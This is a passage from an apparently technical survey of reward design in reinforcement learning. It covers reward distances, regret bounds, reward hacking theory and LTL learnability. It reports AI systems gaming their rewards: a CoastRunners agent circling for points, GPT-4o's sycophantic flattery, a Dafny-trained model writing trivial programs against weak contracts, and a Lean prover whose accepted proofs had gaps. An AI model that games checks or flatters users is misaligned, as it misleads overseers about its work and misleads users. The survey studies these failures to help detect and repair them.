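Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between rewards for the same grid world that Booth and colleagues used. When the practitioners could see the coefficient, they chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often than when they saw only the reward functions. Their perceived workload fell by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of them preferred having the coefficient. The results are encouraging, but this was a pilot study with 11 people and one small task. The coefficient also requires someone to rank runs first, which may be the hard part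 when the runs are long or complicated.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers also want to know how far a learned reward is from the true reward. Comparing the two rewards' values directly doesn't work, because potential-based shaping changes the values without changing the optimal policies.

EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes such differences first. It replaces each reward R with

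C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from fixed distributions, the same one for both states. If R includes a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contributes Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), and everything else that involves Φ cancels. The shaping disappears. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of steps:

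distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 if one adjusted reward is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if they are exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues later developed a family of distances called STARC, which also adjusts each reward and standardises its size before comparing them. They proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, where regret is the true return lost by following the learned reward. A small STARC distance therefore guarantees that optimising the learned reward loses little true return.

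However, distances like EPIC need the true reward for comparison, as Muslimani and colleagues point out. Researchers have the true reward when they hide a game's score from the agent, as Christiano and colleagues did with Atari. Nobody has one for how helpful an answer is, so developers can't use these distances to check the reward models they most need to check.

### Low error and high regret

Developers can measure how well a reward model predicts judgements it hasn't seen. In 2024, Fluri and colleagues studied whether low error in these predictions guarantees a good policy. The coffee robot example shows why it may not. Suppose the building also has a loading bay where the robot always gets stuck, so the true return for going there is 0. In the data, one run in 1,000 goes there. The reward model wrongly gives those runs a return of 2 and scores all the others correctly.

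The learned reward has an average error of just 0.002, but the policy that maximises it goes to the loading bay every time and never delivers any coffee, because the dry route is worth only 0.826 with γ = 0.99.

A low enough average error would rule this out. The loading bay can score higher than the dry route only if the error on it is at least 0.826, which adds about 0.0008 to the average. A reward model with a smaller average error can't make this mistake. If only one run in a million goes to the loading bay, however, the threshold drops to about 0.0000008.

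Fluri and colleagues prove that if a reward model's expected error on the data distribution is low enough, its worst-case regret is low too. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because it only gives a better estimate of the expected error, and the theorem applies even when that error is known exactly. Data about the situations a policy might reach does help.

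Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Suppose the coffee robot starts out going to the loading bay once in 1,000 runs and otherwise takes the dry route. After training with a penalty of β = 1, it goes to the loading bay in about 3 of every 1,000 runs. With β = 0.1, it goes there in more than 99% of runs. A strong enough penalty works, but a developer who can't see the error doesn't know how strong it must be.

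### Proofs about learned rewards

*From Axioms to Algorithms*, the Lean framework for certifying reward models, is based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if a person's preferences between gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Lean can check that this conclusion follows from these four axioms.

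Two other steps are assumptions. The first is that the raters' preferences satisfy the axioms. The circular majorities in the previous section violate one of them, transitivity, even though each rater was consistent. The second is that training has found the utility function that the theorem describes. The framework doesn't yet construct that function.

Even a complete certificate would be little evidence that the reward is right, because ranking gambles by their average reward satisfies the axioms no matter what number each outcome gets. For example, a reward of 1 for spilling the coffee and 0 for delivering it satisfies them.

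A more informative proof would be about the reward model's scores. Suppose a robot's reward model is a tiny neural network with two inputs between 0 and 1, progress p and wetness w:

r = max(0, p − w) − 2 × max(0, w − 0.2)

The designer wants r to be negative whenever w is at least 0.5. In that range, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second subtracts at least 0.6, so r is at most −0.1.

Large networks are hard to verify. Each max(0, …) unit can be on or off, so a network with n of them can have up to 2^n cases, and simple bounds soon become too loose to prove anything. Solvers can avoid checking most of these cases. In 2017, the solver Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units. Some reward models for language have 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a proof of this kind for one that large.

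A faster solver would solve only part of the problem, because no formula like "w is at least 0.5" defines a harmful answer. Narrower requirements are easier to state, for example that adding a compliment to the user never raises an answer's score. A developer can take 1,000 answers and 50 compliments, run the reward model on all 50,000 combinations and check whether any scores higher than the original answer. The result would be exact for those combinations but would not cover other answers or compliments.

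## How each reward holds up when a policy is optimised against it

A reward that ranks behaviour correctly at the start of training may rank it wrongly later, because training changes the behaviour being scored. At first, the policy mostly produces ordinary runs. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most reward, including runs that no designer, rater or specification writer anticipated.

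Researchers distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy, which the agent trains on.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

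where J is the expected return. A change from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes the behaviour worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return. The definition covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones, because training often stops short of the optimum and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

Their example is a robot that earns a separate reward for each room it cleans:

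| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

A designer can sometimes leave details out safely, but only if the missing details together matter no more than any single remaining detail.

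The cleaning robot has only eight policies, because it either cleans or skips each of three rooms. Allowing policies that act at random makes unhackable proxies almost impossible. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

For example, suppose the coffee robot's proxy reward is the usual 1 for delivery, with γ = 0.99, and the true reward also subtracts 1 when the robot reaches the wet floor.

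| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Dry route | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Short route | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Dry route with probability 0.6, otherwise stand still | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order, but the proxy ranks the short route above the random policy in the last row, while the true reward ranks it below. On a scale from the worst policy to the best, the short route scores 79% on the proxy and 45% on the true reward. The two rewards therefore disagree about whether the short route is better than any mixture of the best and worst policies that scores between 45% and 79%. Such disagreements can be avoided only if every policy has the same score on both scales, in which case the two rankings are identical.

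That argument works for robots that toss a coin once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that depend only on the current state, using the fact that a return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The theorem still holds if only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. But a neural network can usually shift its action probabilities by any small amount, so its policies don't form a finite set.

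The definition is strict, as its inventors concede. A single misranked pair of terrible policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach them. In the table above, the dry route is best under both rewards, so full optimisation does no harm. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

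Suppose the reference robot takes each coffee route half the time. With γ = 0.99, the best policy for the proxy earns a true return of 0.83, compared with the reference robot's 0.60, so there is no hacking. With γ = 0.95, the best policy for the proxy takes the short route and earns a true return of 0.28, compared with the reference robot's 0.33, so the proxy is hackable. Comparing against the reference robot is closer to what engineers worry about, which is that training leaves them worse off than before.

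The theorem by Skalse and colleagues rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often hacking happens. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues that tried hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues advise treating a learned reward as a tool for training a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### The boat race

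The best-known failure of a hand-written reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The agent repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

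In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, score rose with progress along the course until an agent searched hard enough to find a lagoon where it could keep hitting targets without finishing. OpenAI had assumed that score and progress would rise together. The score probably looks like a sensible measure to anyone who watches people play, because players hit targets as they drive the course.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based, like the bonus for riding the bicycle towards the goal. Without discounting, a potential that measured progress around the course would give no net reward for a circle that ends where it began. But that alone would not get the boat to the finish. The game did not reward progress itself, so the potential-based shaping would be the only reward, and every policy would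 have the same return. The designer would also need to add a reward for finishing.

This failure was easy to notice because the video showed that the boat was not racing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. In the same post, OpenAI warned that if a neural network extrapolates a reward to new situations, it may assign high rewards to behaviour that serves no real goal.

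### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Using human raters would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised answers against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

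In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

KL measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting version, as in the penalty described earlier. R is the gain in the true score since the start of training, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope of R with respect to d is α − β − β log d, so the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

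For a worked example, take α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration:

| KL | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

A KL of 20 means that the trained policy makes its typical answer about 500 million times as likely as it was at the start. For an answer of 200 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.1 per token. The formula predicts that all gains are lost at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

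The engineer running the training sees the proxy's score, not this column. A KL penalty or an early stop can keep the policy near the peak, but finding the peak requires new human judgements during training. The constants depend on the reward model, so engineers can't simply reuse the peak from one project in the next. Gao and colleagues found that the constants vary smoothly with the size of the reward model, but they reported no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this gap in their work as open.

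The experiment used another neural network as the "truth", so it measured how two networks come to disagree, and real people may disagree with a reward model in other ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences stood in for the truth, and the win rate again rose and then fell. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. Longer answers can win comparisons easily, but correcting for length didn't prevent the decline either and may have made it worse.

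Gao's formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact equation. In the creative writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy trained with the reasoning judge also peaked and then declined.

The cause is probably the same as with the loading bay in the previous section: training makes rare, overrated answers common.

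### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

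The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An extra signal can do this even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.73. The flattering answer overtakes it once their share passes about 43%, and at 50% it wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

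Most of the tests before release missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it now calls wrong. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward, and a test that shares the reward's error can't reveal it.

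The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed problems with the model's behaviour and changed its system prompt. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it includes no measurements of how much each change contributed. The failure also differs from the curve that Gao and colleagues found, in which the proxy failed to predict the judge's scores. In this case some users preferred the flattering answers, so even a perfect model of their clicks would have rewarded flattery, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

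### Contracts that ask for too little

Flattery doesn't affect a program verifier's verdict on a contract, and the verdict doesn't become less reliable as a policy moves away from its starting point. Whether that is enough for the reward to hold up under optimisation depends on the contract. Tan's thesis on training models to write Dafny programs gives an unusually full account of what can go wrong.

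In the first run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on tasks adapted from APPS, a collection of programming problems. For each task, the model received a contract and had to write a program that met it. Programs earned full credit if Dafny verified them and partial credit if they only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 steps.

The software had logged the model's programs for the five held-out tasks throughout training, and Tan then read them. The programs had become short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. For one task, about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0 every time, and Dafny correctly accepted it.

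Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract contained a helper function that computed the required answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called that function. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but only the cowbell program is useless to its user. The farm program gives the right area, although the model has learned nothing about working out areas.

Partial credit also affected the reward, because the model could earn some for templates that compiled but proved nothing. The 0.581 is therefore not the share of programs that passed verification, though the thesis's abstract calls it "verified reward". The five tasks show that hacking happened and how, but they are too few to show how much of the increase came from it.

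### What remained after filtering

Tan repaired the reward by filtering the tasks, relying on a language model's judgement rather than a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on how faithful the contract was to the problem, how much of the solution it revealed and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS.

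| Run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7-billion-parameter model | Average reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, 7-billion-parameter model | Average reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, 30-billion-parameter model | Tasks verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 suggests that much of the original score depended on tasks that were weak, leaky or trivial. It doesn't measure hacking alone, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan changed the answer format at the same time.

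Such tasks also make training easier, because GRPO needs a mix of passes and failures to learn from. If each of eight attempts passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸,

which is 99% when p is 0.5 and only 8% when p is 0.01. A weak contract raises p. Without the weak contracts, Tan's reward was more honest but taught the model less often, and the second run lost most of its progress by the end.

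In the third run, a larger model could try each task up to four times and saw Dafny's error messages after a failure. Success on the first attempt earned 1, and each extra attempt cut the reward by a quarter. The model lost 0.5 if it changed the contract or told Dafny to skip a proof.

The abstract reports that this setup raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, the figures given in the first section, but the table shows that they come from different runs. The 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward after one attempt, including partial credit. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that the larger model verified within four attempts. The comparable rise, within the third run, was from 5.4% to 31.1%. By the end of that run, only about 10% of individual attempts passed verification.

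The model had mainly learned to produce valid programs. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%. It rarely recovered from a failed proof, and 87 of the 90 successes in a log of 320 held-out runs came on the first attempt. The filter also let mildly leaky contracts through, so some of these successes may have been easier than they look.

When the model writes the specification itself, as in *Re:Form* and *SpecRL*, it can create the weakness instead of finding it.

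### Flaws in the checker

Dafny did nothing wrong in Tan's experiments. In a rarer kind of failure, the checking software itself accepts something false.

The clearest case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes proofs in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes training it with a reward of 1 if Lean verified a proof and 0 otherwise. Soon after the model's release, Lean users found at least three of its published proofs that were incomplete but had passed. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, that the flaw was in Lean's front end, which reads a proof and passes it to the kernel, and not in the kernel itself. Under certain conditions, the front end failed to report that a proof had a gap, and the theorem never reached the kernel.

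Lean's developers have since fixed the flaw. *LeanTree* (2025) also judged two of the proofs incorrect. On some problems, DeepSeek's version with 7 billion parameters had beaten the one with 671 billion, and the paper suggested that this might be because only the smaller one had learned to exploit the flaw. This explanation is plausible, but the paper inferred it from finished proofs, not from training records.

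Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much the flaw could inflate a score. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version on 659 Putnam problems, using a Lean release from before the fix. They then used Lean to list the axioms each accepted proof depended on, and removed the proofs that had a hidden gap.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
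|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent attempts, four times as much work added five apparent solutions but only one real one. With tree search, most of the additional solutions held up, and the audited total rose from 16 to 25. No training was involved, so searching harder against a flawed check can alone widen the gap between apparent and real solutions. These are single runs, and Vamshi and Yang don't claim that tree search caused the extra false proofs.

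The same audit found no false proofs from two other provers. Some provers trained with reinforcement learning do exploit loopholes that increase their reward, but the evidence doesn't yet support the broader claim in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) that all of them will find and exploit any such loophole.

A stricter check would have exposed the flaw in the DeepSeek proofs before publication. AlphaProof's developers used one such check, which is having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Rute lists several checks, because each can miss errors that another catches. In the same discussion, another user warned that the next flaw might escape the axiom check, and recommended using the safest available checks during training, since a developer who finds a flaw afterwards has already paid for the computing.

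Errors in the statements are much more common than errors in the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The tests raised 4,833 warnings, and about 400 came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. These counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several variants. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can earn its reward without doing the mathematics. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and division by zero as 0 too. A translator who forgets this can turn a hard theorem into an easy one or a false one.

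### How training amplifies a small error

Rewards based on a final answer also depend on a checker, either a set of rules that compares the answer with a stored one or a language model that judges whether the two agree. Either kind of checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and these two mistakes have very different effects when a policy is optimised against the reward.

If the stored answer is 1/2 and the rules reject 0.5, the model loses some rewards it deserved and learns to write fractions. This slows training and may make the model look weaker than it is, but it doesn't reward bad mathematics. Accepting a wrong answer is much worse, because the model can learn to repeat it.

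Imagine that one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that always passes, and that honest answers pass 20% of the time. The developer keeps only the accepted answers and trains the model to reproduce them. The odds of the trick then grow fivefold in each round:

| Round | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 76% |

At the start of training, a checker with this weakness would look excellent, since it would wrongly accept only about one answer in 1,000. So a checker's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will hold up when a policy is trained against it, and the same is true of a reward model's average error.

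The calculation assumes that honest answers don't improve. If they passed 90% of the time, the odds of the trick would grow by only 11% per round. Tricks should therefore spread fastest on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly. The audit by Vamshi and Yang fits this pattern, because the false proofs appeared only on the Putnam problems, the hardest of their four benchmarks for that prover. Vamshi and Yang suggest another explanation for the lack of false proofs on the two physics benchmarks, which is that the prover may have known too little physics to set up the trick.

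### Finding and repairing the error

The approaches differ less in whether someone can exploit them than in where the fault lies and who is likely to notice it.

| Reward | Where the fault usually lies | How it comes to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | A missing term or a bad weight | Someone watches the agent | Edit the reward and retrain |
| Reward model | The raters' judgements, or how the network generalises from them | New human judgements disagree with the score | Collect new comparisons, or stop training earlier |
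| Verifier reward, weak contract | The contract or theorem statement | Someone reads it beside an accepted output | Strengthen or remove the task |
| Verifier reward, faulty checker | The checking software | A stricter checker rejects accepted proofs | Fix the software and recheck the proofs |

A car that is slightly too willing to take risks is harder to spot than a boat that drives in circles, as the reviews of driving rewards showed. In either case, the designer can at least point to the line in the reward that caused the behaviour, but a reward model has no such line. Its parameters don't show which answers it overrates, and each round of new comparisons can fix the known errors while leaving others for the policy to exploit.

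Verifier rewards have an advantage because people can recheck old outputs. A year after the model's release, Vamshi and Yang could identify, without asking any raters, every accepted proof that depended on the hidden gap, which nobody can do for flattering answers. Weak contracts are harder to find because each must be compared with its original problem, but a corrected contract stays corrected however long training lasts.

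When a reward is derived from a temporal logic formula, a translation guarantee covers only policies that maximise the reward, so heavy optimisation is desirable. But the guarantee extends only to what the formula specifies. If the formula omits the wet floor, better training will make the robot cross it more reliably.

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues allows a proxy to be completely safe when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. A sound proof checker can meet that condition if the goal is to prove a particular theorem and someone has stated it correctly, because the developer then wants exactly what the checker tests. If the developer also wants the proof to be readable or the program to be fast, the checker's verdict becomes an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure those qualities.

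## What each approach costs as tasks grow

A reward can describe a task correctly and still be impractical to use. Training takes experience and computing power, and people have to write the specification, adjust the weights or compare the answers. Growth in a task affects each approach differently, because running a robot for years, adding errands to a list and judging longer answers each require more of different resources.

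### Learning "always" and "eventually"

For ordinary discounted rewards, some learning algorithms have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

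Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Deliver the coffee within 30 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver the coffee" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't delivered it yet might still do so. "Never touch a wet floor" also fails, because a robot that has avoided wet floors so far might still touch one later. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements like this last one.

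A task with two states, docked and out, shows why. Suppose a robot must stay in its dock forever, and at each step it chooses one of two latches. The first always holds. The second slips with probability p, and once the robot is out, it can't return. If the robot always chooses the first latch, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it always chooses the second, the latch eventually slips, however small p is, so that probability is 0.

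The robot doesn't know which latch is bad, so it has to try them. The chance that it sees no slip in N tries is at least (1 − p)^N. It can then only guess, and whatever rule it uses for guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of two buildings, one with a bad left latch and one with a bad right latch. Its chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p),

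which is the bound that Yang and colleagues derive for every formula without a fixed horizon. With δ = 0.1, the robot needs about 160 tries if p is one in 100, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. If it doesn't know p, no number of tries is enough.

A discounted reward avoids the problem by setting a weaker requirement. If the robot earns 1 for each step in the dock and γ = 0.99, the good latch is worth 100. A bad latch that slips once in a million steps is worth 99.99, so a robot that picks it loses almost no reward.

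Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if small errors in the estimated transition probabilities lead to only small losses. Discounted rewards are robust, but the objective "stay in the dock" is not. This difference weakens the translation guarantees described earlier, which cover policies exactly optimal for the reward. Alur and colleagues prove that a translation into discounted rewards can't in general extend such a guarantee to nearly optimal policies, at least when each step of the translated task uses no more than one step of the real one.

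Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms for LTL on small examples, varying p between 0.1 and 0.001 in the simplest example. They counted the samples each algorithm needed for a 90% chance of learning a nearly optimal policy. The number rose steeply as p fell, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop training.

How much this matters depends on how long the robot has to work. If it makes five decisions per second, a one-in-a-million slip happens about every 2.3 days. That is a serious fault in a robot that must stay docked for a year, but not in one that makes ten-minute deliveries. For most deliveries, the designer can set a deadline, which makes the formula learnable. In plain LTL, a time limit such as "stay dry for 100 steps" needs 100 separate terms, but some specification languages have a shorter notation.

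The variant of LTL for finite runs is not enough unless run length also has a known limit. Without that limit, its goals amount to eventually reaching a target state, and a learner can't tell how long to wait.

### What the learner has to know

The impossibility result assumes that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. If an engineer can guarantee that each latch either never slips or has at least a 1 in 100 chance of slipping at each step, a bad latch has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 tries, so the robot can test both latches and stop. Several algorithms use a similar guarantee about the smallest nonzero transition probability. Others need to know which transitions are possible.

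Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves. The recurrence time T is roughly how long a run needs, with probability at least 1 − ε, to visit every state in such a set twice, which is enough to establish how it will behave forever.

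The algorithm builds a model of the environment from its samples. It assumes that any action it has tried too few times is certain to lead to success, so the best policy in the model tries such an action. Each trial lasts T steps, and the algorithm stops when its policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial if T is counted as one of the inputs.

But T can be huge. For the latch that slips once in a million steps, T is about 2.3 million steps when ε = 0.1. Perez and colleagues also give an upper limit on T based on the smallest transition probability. With only ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and the same ε, this limit is about 600 billion steps. Few environments would come close to it, but someone who knows only the number of states and the smallest probability can't rule it out.

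A newer algorithm doesn't need the promise. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, let the algorithm guess the smallest transition probability and lower the guess in stages. In stage k, the guess, the tolerance and the allowed chance of failure are all 1/2^k. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. Once the guess is below the true value, each stage's policy is within the tolerance of the best, except for the allowed chance of failure.
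2. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a gap between the best of them and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal.
3. The allowed chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

After some stage, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies. Their proof covers goals of reaching a target state, and other LTL goals can be reduced to these. This result is stronger than earlier ones. The algorithm that accompanies the limit-average translation converges to the best value, but users can't tell from it when optimal policies appear. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, a 2025 method with a guarantee on regret can go on producing suboptimal policies forever.

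The new result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because nobody can tell when the good stages have begun. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20, but an engineer who doesn't know that probability can't identify the stage. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. This is encouraging for training, but someone who has to certify the robot on a particular day still needs a model of the environment or a deadline in the formula.

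### Tasks that need more memory

In an office with 40 squares, the coffee robot had 80 pairs of location and machine state to learn about. Longer tasks can need much more memory. If the robot has ten errands to run in any order, the automaton needs a state for each combination of finished errands, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 states and 40,960 pairs. With 20 errands there are about 42 million pairs. If the order is fixed, ten errands need only 11 states and 440 pairs, so a designer can greatly reduce the number of pairs by imposing an acceptable order.

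Tasks that never end can need fewer automaton states than one might expect. Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state automaton for a robot that must visit two offices over and over, forever. The automaton waits for a visit to one office, then for a visit to the other, then starts again. It can ignore visits out of turn because the robot has to come back to every office anyway. The same design needs 11 states for ten offices.

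A neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each pair, so a large product doesn't rule out learning. But training still has to cover enough of the pairs for the network to learn what to do in them. Large automata also undermine the argument that specifications are easy to read. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) complain in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that translating temporal logic into reward machines typically produces large automata that obscure the original task.

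A designer can keep reward machines small by defining their events with signal temporal logic formulas. A formula such as "the car has kept a safe distance for the last two seconds" becomes a single event that a machine can react to. The designer can also run several small machines side by side and use a weighted sum of their rewards. These are easier to read than one large automaton, but the designer has to choose the weights, as with a hand-written reward.

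### Refining a specification that is too coarse

A specification that only passes or fails a run gives the agent very little to learn from. If a task has four stages and an untrained agent completes each one time in ten, it completes all four once in 10,000 attempts. The other 9,999 attempts all get the same failing result. Shaping can help by adding hints, and another remedy is to make the specification itself more detailed.

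Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, automate this with a system called AutoSpec. It works on specifications in SpectRL, a language for tasks such as "reach this region, then that one, while staying out of a third". Software turns the specification into a graph in which each edge is a small task of getting from one region to another, and an existing algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec looks at where its runs succeeded and failed, and tries a series of repairs. These were the results in small navigation tasks that the researchers designed to test one repair each:

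| Problem | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | Cut the region down to the part that runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Mark the places where runs failed as unsafe | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint halfway | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points lead nowhere | Keep only the starting points that worked | 40% | 80% |

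One more repair adds a detour through another region when the direct path is blocked.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies a repaired specification also satisfies the old one, so the software can't weaken the task to make it easier, as the language models in *Re:Form* did. It also can't add a requirement that the author forgot, except by accident. The last row of the table needs some caution because, if the robot can't choose where it starts, dropping the hopeless starting points may raise the measured success rate without making the robot any better.

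A larger test used 100 rooms and a four-stage route, with alternative paths through two of the stages. AutoSpec raised the chance of completing the whole route from near 0% to about 60%, or about 88% per stage. On randomly generated 100-room layouts, the success rate was about 60% with AutoSpec and 20% without it. Training took an average of 390 seconds instead of 240 because the system trained policies for four to seven extra edges. AutoSpec also helped a simulated robot arm find its way around an invisible wall.

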